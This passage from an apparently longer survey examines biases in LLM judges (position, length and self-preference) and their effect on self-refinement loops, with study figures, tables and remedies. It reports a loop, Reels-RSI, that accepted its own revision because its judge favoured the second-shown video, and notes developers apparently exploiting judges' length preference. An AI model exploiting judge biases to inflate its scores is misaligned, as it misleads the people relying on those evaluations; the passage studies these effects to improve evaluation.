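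Balancing positions does not necessarily make individual rankings reliable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tested models that rank products or films for recommendation. Giving items at every position a more equal chance of ranking high did not necessarily make the rankings agree when the items were reordered. The form of the request also affects position bias. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most bias, and having the judge make intermediate judgments first produced the least.

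### How large the bias is in current judges

Soumik (2026) concludes that position bias has become negligible. The paper, *Judging the Judges*, was published in April 2026 and has the same main title as Shi and colleagues' paper. It compares nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, judging in both orders, and votes among several models. Soumik ran five judges between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. He tested them on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, 200 pairs from LLMBar (where the worse answer has some superficial appeal), and 375 pairs built to isolate particular biases.

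To test for position bias, Soumik showed each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed it to declare a tie. For every judge, the share of wins for the answer shown first was within 0.04 of the share for the answer shown second. But this test is too easy, because a tie is obviously the right verdict on two identical texts. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always called identical answers a tie, but were heavily biased when the answers were only similar.

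Soumik's MT-Bench results show that order still mattered. GPT-4o declared a tie on 4% of pairs when given one order. Counting verdicts that conflicted between the two orders as ties raised the figure to 21%, so roughly one verdict in six depended on the order or on chance. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ties rose from 3% to 14%.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides better figures for more recent models. Judges compared each pair of real answers in both orders during March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied pairs with human preferences, and JudgeBench supplied harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

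| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

For the best judges, order had almost no effect on these pairs. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict about 4% of the time when the two answers were swapped, which is as often as two runs of an identical prompt would differ. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt, so nearly all of its changes after a swap came from the order.

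Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, which measures how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. This score is harder to interpret because it cannot exceed half the flip rate if a judge never declares a tie, yet Qwen 3 8B has a score of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189. Ties or a different calculation may explain the mismatch.

These flip rates could be too low or too high for a refinement loop. The MT-Bench answers come from models of very unequal strength, so drafts by one model should produce more flips. But Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' reasoning, which may have raised the rates. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that long reasoning nearly removed position effects, which were worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. However, that paper seems to have tested multiple-choice options and the location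 of facts in a text rather than judging.

A judge can look acceptable on one task and be badly biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 12.3% on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, and found 908 pairs on which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and it chose the second position in 68 and the first in 38. Haiku may have done so much worse on SummEval because summaries of the same article resemble each other more than answers from unequal chatbots do.

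### A loop that accepted its own vote design

*Reels-RSI* shows how position bias can distort results even in a loop that looks well designed. The system makes short explainer videos and rewrites the playbook that guides its work. To test a new playbook, it makes videos on four training topics and four held-out ones. A judge compares the old and new videos on each topic three times, without being told which is which, and their order alternates between votes.

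The judge compared the old and new videos three times per topic, alternating their order but always starting the same way, so the new video came second in two of the three votes. A judge that always chose the second video would have approved every new playbook. In the first round, the new videos won 11 of 12 votes on the training topics and 8 of 12 on the held-out ones. All four held-out topics split 2–1, the same score that always choosing the second video would produce. The system accepted the new playbook, and a person approved it after looking at the videos side by side.

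The judging was then repeated three times on the same videos, and the new version won all eight topics every time. But the judge had chosen the second video in 58 of 72 votes, or 81%. When the new video came first, it won 8 of 12 votes on the training topics and 6 of 12 on the held-out ones, which is no clear evidence of improvement. On three topics (a rainbow, buoyancy and a poem), the new version won votes only when it came second. Two other judge models preferred the old version of the poem video, as did a human who had not seen the votes.

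The bias also hid the fact that the new scripts left out thirteen facts from the old ones and added only six. The judge saw still frames and a summary of the storyboard, so it had little chance of detecting the omissions.

*Reels-RSI* now compares how often each version wins when shown first. Let x be the new version's win rate when shown first and y its win rate when shown second. The old version's win rate when shown first is then 1 − y, so the new version wins the topic if x > 1 − y. This is the same as requiring the average of x and y to exceed one half, so the rule gives the two orders equal weight. An even number of votes would have achieved this too. Under the new rule, the first round still passes, but far less convincingly, with five wins and three ties.

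### What each remedy removes and costs

| Remedy | Calls per pair | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | The average lean, over many pairs | Each verdict still depends on position |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | The lean towards either position | Quality gaps look slightly too small |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 2 | Wins that depend on position | Many ties, some of which hide a correct verdict |
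| Both orders, conflicts discarded | 2 | Wins that depend on position | Quality gaps look too large |
| Position term in the ranking model | 1 | The judge's estimated average lean | Single verdicts remain biased |

Discarding conflicts exaggerates differences because it leaves out the pairs the judge found hardest. In the model above, the odds that an answer wins in both orders rather than loses in both are the product of its odds in each order. The log-odds are therefore (d + 1) + (d − 1) = 2d. This cancels the position bonus but doubles the answer's lead, so a true win rate of 55% becomes 60%. Counting each conflict as a tie, worth half a win, gives the same 54% as averaging.

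For a filter, however, requiring a win in both orders can be better. Suppose 45 of 100 revisions are slightly better than the current version (d = 0.2) and 55 are slightly worse (d = −0.2). A filter that judges each revision once, in a random order, accepts 54% of the better ones and 46% of the worse ones, for a net loss of about 1 improvement. A filter that requires a win in both orders accepts only 24% and 16%, for a net gain of about 2. Refine-n-Judge seems to judge each revision in only one order, without this protection.

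Declaring a tie when the two orders give conflicting verdicts can look harmful on benchmarks where one answer is always better, such as LLMBar. There, the rule lowered the agreement of Soumik's five judges with the correct labels by between 1.5 and 11 points. Much of that loss may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a tie, even though a random pick would be right half the time. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels were ties, the rule raised agreement for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Combining it with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5%, using two calls per pair.

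Repeated calls help even without a swap, so a fair test of swapping has to hold the number of calls constant. Wang and colleagues did this on 80 questions, measuring how often GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three people. It agreed on 60.9% of questions with six calls in one order and on 62.5% with three calls in each order. Both methods cost $6.38. The difference is little more than one question, so it could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, which had a stronger bias, gained about 3 percentage points from the same change.

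Adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model can correct for order without a second call to the judge. The term represents the judge's lean towards the first or second answer and is estimated along with the strengths, so with enough verdicts the model can recover the true 55% in the example. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted such a term to MT-Bench verdicts and found an average lean of 0.165 towards the second answer, which gives that answer about a 54% chance of beating an equally good one. The lean varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, about twice the average, so applying the same correction to every judge would make the bias of some worse. If the revision always comes second, the term also cannot separate the effect of position from the difference in quality.

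Conflicting verdicts can also help show which questions are most useful for people to judge. Wang and colleagues sent people the 20% of questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most across orders and repeated calls. Agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, and the cost from $6.38 to $23.10, compared with $30 for one person to judge everything. Some of this gain is automatic, because the human verdicts that replaced GPT-4's appear to be the ones used to measure agreement. But if so, GPT-4 had disagreed with the majority on about 9 of these 16 questions, compared with 30 of all 80, so its inconsistency did help to find its mistakes.

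## Is the preference for longer revisions an error?

Showing a judge the two answers in both orders doesn't control for length, because a longer revision is longer in either position. If judges prefer longer answers and models tend to lengthen what they rewrite, a refinement loop can appear to make steady progress just by adding words.

Whether this preference is an error depends on what the added words contribute. Some researchers point to judges that reward padding. Others reply that longer answers often contain more information, and that people prefer them too. Common judging prompts also encourage length indirectly. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, quote a standard prompt that lists "depth, and level of detail" beside accuracy. Under such a prompt, a judge that picks the more detailed of two equally accurate answers is following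 its instructions.

### Lengthening an answer without improving it

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list before the original, doubling the number of items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2 (8.7%).

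So the best judge of the time could usually recognize crude padding. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found the same with a later version of GPT-4. An answer pasted three times in a row had a win rate below 50% against a single copy.

Revisions rarely pad an answer so crudely. Soumik, whose April 2026 paper compared ways of running a judge, used a subtler test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded each one, to an average of 178 words. The expansions were supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The score in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the shorter. A judge that always called a tie would score 0. The last column comes from 25 pairs, each made up of a long, complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40%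 of its length.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders | Chose the complete answer over the cut one (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

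With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models clearly favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly favored the shorter one. But the evidence that Claude penalizes length is weak. Its score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a difference of six verdicts, and a judge choosing at random would show a preference at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. Claude's preference also disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning.

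In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. This flaw in the test probably makes every judge's results less clear. The judges may also have been right to favor some of the elaboration, since an example or a clearer explanation can help a reader without adding a fact.

Older evidence shows some judges favouring brevity on particular tasks. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored them one at a time. Brevity is part of what makes a summary good, so this may not be a bias.

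Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When the same content was presented both as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. In a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A revision that turns paragraphs into bullet points could therefore gain more from its layout than from its extra words.

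### Do people prefer longer answers too?

To compare a language model's preference for length with people's, Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of conversations from a public dataset in which people had already marked the more helpful one. People tended to choose the longer conversation. GPT-4's choice often matched theirs when they had chosen the longer one, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measure verbosity bias as the difference between these two agreement rates, which was 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5.

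The measure overstates the problem, because a judge can have a large gap without choosing longer answers more often than people do. Suppose that people and the judge each choose the longer answer on 60% of pairs, independently of each other. The judge then agrees with people 60% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 40% of the time when they chose the shorter, a gap of 0.20.

The same adjustment changes the findings of Zou and colleagues, who studied judges of answers to questions about images. They argue that the judges respond more to informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, than to length itself. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one, and equalizing the lengths reduced this gap only to 44.6 points. But people preferred the more informative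 answer on 68% of the pairs, so a judge that chose it equally often, but otherwise at random, would have a gap of 36 points. The published figures imply that GPT-4o chose the more informative answer on about 82% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 74%, so both chose it more often than people did, though Gemini only slightly. GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative, which probably inflates its own figure.

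Some of what remains is plainly error. In one example, the question was about a park's name, which the photograph did not show. The judge preferred an answer that invented a name over one that said the name was not visible, although the same model answered correctly when asked directly.

Recent votes also show that people tend to prefer longer replies in ordinary chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous replies during their own conversations. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time and lost 20%; the rest were ties. These votes don't separate the effect of length from that of better content.

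### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the effect of length statistically in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Its developers did not control for length at first, because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could raise their scores by being wordy. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

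The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, with answer lengths L_m and L_b, the estimated chance that m wins is

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and the θ terms are the strengths of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ_m is how much length matters for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 100 extra words to 200 changes this term more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for the baseline.

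After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set L_m equal to L_b, which makes the length term zero. They then average the resulting predictions over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate. They don't change the answers themselves, so this rate is a prediction of what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had matched, based on how its verdicts varied with length.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same change of instructions. The correction also raised the rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could be partly luck.

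The gain in correlation is evidence that the judge overvalued length, because the human votes were not corrected for length. If the judge had favored length only as much as the voters did, the correction should have lowered the correlation. Most of the models that fell furthest were open models with long answers, and Dubois and colleagues think the models' developers may have exploited the judge's preference for length.

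Correcting for length creates a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the terrible results of the cut answers to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m reduced the win rate to 12.2%. A simpler method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was far easier to exploit, and the same trick produced a gain of 40.8 points.

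LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this kind of regression to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, with terms for length, headings, bold type and lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If the coefficient is per standard deviation, as the method suggests, a length difference of one standard deviation raises an even chance of winning to about 56%. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh place and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and emotional tone.

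LMSYS warns that this analysis is observational, so length may be a proxy for quality. For example, explaining the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. Scale AI ran a similar regression and found that voters also preferred replies that took longer to load. It suggests that users associate waiting with careful thought, but another trait that slow models share could also explain the result.

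### What people prefer at the same length

Hu and colleagues controlled for length by comparing answers of similar length instead of using the statistical correction. They had GPT-4 write reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five word ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000, and compared each answer under test with the reference from the same range. Twenty-five people who work in technology or research also judged the answers, five for each part of the dataset.

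The table gives win rates for GPT-4's answers under three different instructions. The ordinary reference is GPT-4's answer without any special instruction.

| Instruction | People, ordinary reference | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled by regression | People, reference of matched length | Judge, reference of matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
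| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With the ordinary reference, people were about as sensitive to length as the judge. Moving from concise to detailed answers raised the human win rate by 51 points and the judge's by 50. People preferred the concise answers less often than the judge did. This supports the view that preferring longer answers is not an error, at least when nobody has tuned the answers to score well with the judge.

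Hu and colleagues say the regression is badly wrong because it differs from the human figures by up to 24 points. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the regression estimates preference at equal length and the people were comparing answers of unequal length. Compared with the human figures at matched length, which are a better standard, the regression is 6 points too high for concise answers and about right for detailed ones. It still overcorrects for detailed answers that were also relevant and logical, which people preferred 59% of the time at matched length, 10 points more than the regression estimated. The error was larger for concise answers by Llama 3 70B, where the regression estimated 25.7% and the human figure at matched length was 7.2%.

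For the last instruction in the table, about half of the advantage that people saw disappeared at matched length. Other gains shrank less. Hu and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter model before and after training on preferences, and found that its answers grew from 184 to 267 words. The training raised its win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary reference and by 7.0 points at matched length.

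### How length changes as answers are refined

Answers can grow or shrink as a model revises them, depending on the model, the prompt and how wordy the original answer is. In SHL0MS and Hermes Agent's tests, Claude Haiku 3.5 mainly deleted text, while Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded its word limits. When Cayir and colleagues had GPT-4 write deliberately wordy answers and ran them through their filtered loop, the average length fell by 52%.

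Shortening can also make an answer worse. When a weak model deletes useful details, a judge is right to prefer the longer original. Soumik's cut answers show that judges recognize obvious losses of this kind.

For loops that lengthen answers, Hu and colleagues' word ranges give a useful baseline, since those answers were first drafts with no revision at all. The judge compared them with ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

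| Average length | Judge's win rate against the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 21% |
| 355 words | 47% |
| 541 words | 63% |
| 708 words | 71% |
| 913 words | 67% |

Asking for an answer about twice as long was enough to win 71% of comparisons. A refined answer that has doubled in length and wins at the same rate may therefore have gained nothing from the criticism and rewriting. The longest answers did slightly worse than those of about 700 words, so a loop driven only by the judge's preference for length should eventually stop improving its score.

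A bias toward longer answers does less harm when ranking different systems than when comparing successive revisions. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers and found that all of them tended to prefer the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. Their ranking of systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the bias didn't favour any particular system. Neither condition is likely to hold in a loop that lengthens answers, because successive versions are often nearly equal and the bias always favours the later one.

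Longer answers can also make a judge less accurate, whichever version it prefers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the answers in six datasets by length and tested four current judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets. On a fourth, it was highest for moderately short answers, and on a fifth, some judges did better with longer ones. The effect depends on the task, so accuracy could drop over rounds of revision but won't always.

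### When the extra words fix an omission

Controlling for length can hide a real improvement if the revision is longer because the original left something out. Suppose a model revises 100 answers. Fifty of the originals omit a necessary step, which the revisions add in 100 extra words each. The judge prefers these revisions 90% of the time. The other 50 only change the wording, stay the same length, and win 50% of the time.

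The revisions win 70% of the time overall, but those of equal length win only half the time. A regression with one term for the revision and one for length therefore attributes the entire advantage to length. With the length difference set to zero, it gives a win rate of 50%, as though revising had not improved the answers.

Now suppose that the 100 extra words were padding and the judge liked the padding. The word counts and verdicts would be the same, and so would the corrected win rate of 50%, but this time that rate would be right. No regression on these data can distinguish the two cases. Someone has to read the added text, or at least check whether it contains something the question required.

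The method has even less evidence to use if every revision is longer by about the same amount. No pairs are then equal in length, so the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare answers as if they were the same length. That assumption is reasonable for a leaderboard, which compares models that anyone can ask to write more, but less so for a single draft, where the reader gets the whole answer, including whatever the revision added.

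### Truncation, word limits and instructions

Cutting both versions to the same length is a simple control, but it damages the longer one. Judges nearly always preferred Soumik's complete answers to versions with 60% of the text cut at a sentence boundary. Removing that much content doesn't isolate the effect of length, and Autoreason's length-matched test had the same weakness.

Comparing the revision with a first draft of the same length avoids this. For a 600-word revision, the writing model can also produce a fresh answer of about 600 words, and the judge compares the two. This applies Hu and colleagues' method to refinement. If the revision wins, refinement has done more than asking for a longer answer would have. If the fresh draft also contains the missing step, the original omitted it because it was too short, and no criticism was needed to fix it. The method requires an extra draft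 for each revision, and Hu and colleagues caution that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

A word limit in the task controls length before judging. A revision that adds an omitted point then has to remove something less useful, and a program, rather than a judge, can count the words. GPT-4's average length fell within the requested range in all five of Hu and colleagues' sets, but Sonnet 4.6's overruns show that the loop has to enforce the limit. The limit must also suit the question, because one that is too tight forces the writer to leave things out.

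Instructing the judge is the easiest remedy, but it has the weakest support. Soumik found no prompt or method that consistently reduced verbosity bias across models, and his table shows that more elaborate prompts often increased it. However, his rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning but not conciseness, so it may have encouraged the preference for longer answers. The most elaborate prompt brought Claude Sonnet 4 much closer to human verdicts on MT-Bench, but also moved it from slightly favouring short answers to slightly favouring long ones. Less verbosity bias, as Soumik measured it, therefore does not necessarily mean better agreement with people.

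Cayir and colleagues included conciseness among their criteria, and their loop shortened the wordy answers. They did not run the loop without that criterion, so its contribution is unknown.

Zou and colleagues had more success by having the judge first write a corrected version of the candidate answers, removing unsupported claims and keeping valid details. The judge then compares each candidate with this version. This method reduced the preference for informative but wrong answers by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. It suits revisions that add facts, because the judge has to check each addition. It helps less when a revision adds accurate but unnecessary reflection to an essay.

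## Do judges favour their own writing, or what they are told about it?

Matching two answers for length and showing them in both orders doesn't control for who wrote them. A judge may favour its own writing because of features of the text, such as familiar phrasing. It may also respond to a note in the prompt that names the author or calls an answer a revision. Deleting the note removes only the second effect.

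If one model writes every version of an answer, self-preference should raise all their scores about equally and not change their ranking. It can change the ranking when the versions have different authors, for example when a model revises a person's essay and then judges its revision against the original.

### Evidence for self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with ones by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries.

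The researchers collected no human ratings of the summaries, but they could compare the judges' choices with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged only on quality and agreed about it, the rate at which GPT-4 chose its own summaries over GPT-3.5's and the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose its own over GPT-4's would add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models. This could reflect different standards for a good summary, with each model writing to its own, rather than a bias towards its own writing.

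GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge the correlation doesn't prove it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation that doesn't require recognition. They argue that judges favour text with low perplexity, which is text that a model finds easy to predict. If the model gives the t-th token of a text probability p_t, based on the tokens before it, then

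$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because models tend to generate tokens to which they assign high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Most judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong when another model had written the answer as when the judge had. The explanation hasn't been tested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because GPT-4 doesn't provide the probabilities needed for the test.

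That measurement is doubtful. Wataoka and colleagues define self-preference as how much more often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer than when they prefer the other one. For GPT-4, the two rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a bias of 0.520. The measure has the same weakness as Saito and colleagues' measure of verbosity bias. According to the published counts, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons (88%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (90%). A judge that chose GPT-4's answer at random 88% of the time would have a bias of 0.75. Most of the 0.520 therefore reflects how often people preferred GPT-4's answer.

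Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, separated quality from preference more carefully. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored one another's captions and their own. The researchers standardized the scores for each judge to remove differences in severity, then for each writer to remove differences in quality. The resulting score is positive when a judge rated a writer's captions higher than the other judges did. All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions, which would be very unlikely without self-preference. These scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. They depend partly on which other judges are included, and leaving out one outlying judge raised Qwen's score to 0.93.

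The type of judgment also matters. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that check answers to health questions against a list of criteria. Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, but few criteria for essays and advice are of this kind.

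### How much of it is a measurement error?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied this preference using questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were correct. Harmful self-preference, in which the judge chooses its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge was bad at answering.

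A judge may choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself, because if it can't solve the problem, it may accept the same mistake from any model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 52% of the time. Only the 8-point difference can be due to authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this kind of baseline to earlier findings, and only 51% of the examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

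Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite Roytburg and colleagues' paper as attributing almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. This may overstate the result. The paper's abstract appears to say that the examples that remained significant after the correction account for 89.6% of the total preference, so most of it would have survived. It is safer to conclude that about half of the reported examples cannot be distinguished from ordinary mistakes.

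Chae and colleagues had models judge selections of story elements instead of prose. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored each of the 300 selections three times, without being told which model had made it. They gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story was worth telling.

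Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others', by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. To account for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the general effect of interest while allowing for differences between groups:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

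The variable "self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The u terms allow for harsh and lenient judges, for models that choose well or badly, and for good and bad individual selections. β_S is then the number of extra points a judge gives its own selections.

With all ten judges, the estimate of self-preference, β_S, was 0.181. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each gave at least 81% of their ratings in every category as one of two neighbouring scores. Judges that barely distinguish between answers can appear to favour their own. If a judge gives everything about 5.5 and the other judges rate its selections poorly, the regression predicts that it will score them low too, and the difference counts as favouritism.

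Removing judges after seeing their scores is debatable, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, allowing the self-preference effect to differ between them. The average stayed at 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, so they found no clear average bias. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 across judges, so some could still favour themselves while others do the opposite.

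It is also weak evidence against the perplexity explanation. Chae and colleagues argue that a model should find its own selections the most familiar, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so it lacked the phrasing that makes a model's own prose easy for it to predict.

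### The effect of "your own"

Chae and colleagues' second experiment tested the effect of the labels directly. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when it wasn't told the source. The judge then scored each selection six times, three times labelled as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

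The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. The actual source made no significant difference. The table shows how much each judge's average score changed from its earlier average without labels.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
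| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. For most judges, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. For GPT-5.5, the second label lowered scores but the first did not raise them.

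The effect also appeared with real prose, though it was smaller and less uniform. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a common style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar result in 2024. When they swapped the source labels on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as its own. The swap had no clear effect with their second set of summaries or on Llama 2.

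When a label names a model, the model's reputation also affects the score. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Gemini appeared biased against its own work. Chae and colleagues therefore used labels that did not name a model.

A refinement loop can easily include such labels. A prompt that asks a model to compare "your previous answer" with "another assistant's suggestion" gives the previous answer an advantage, and the size of the effect in these experiments suggests that this advantage could decide a close comparison.

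### Telling the judge that an answer is a revision

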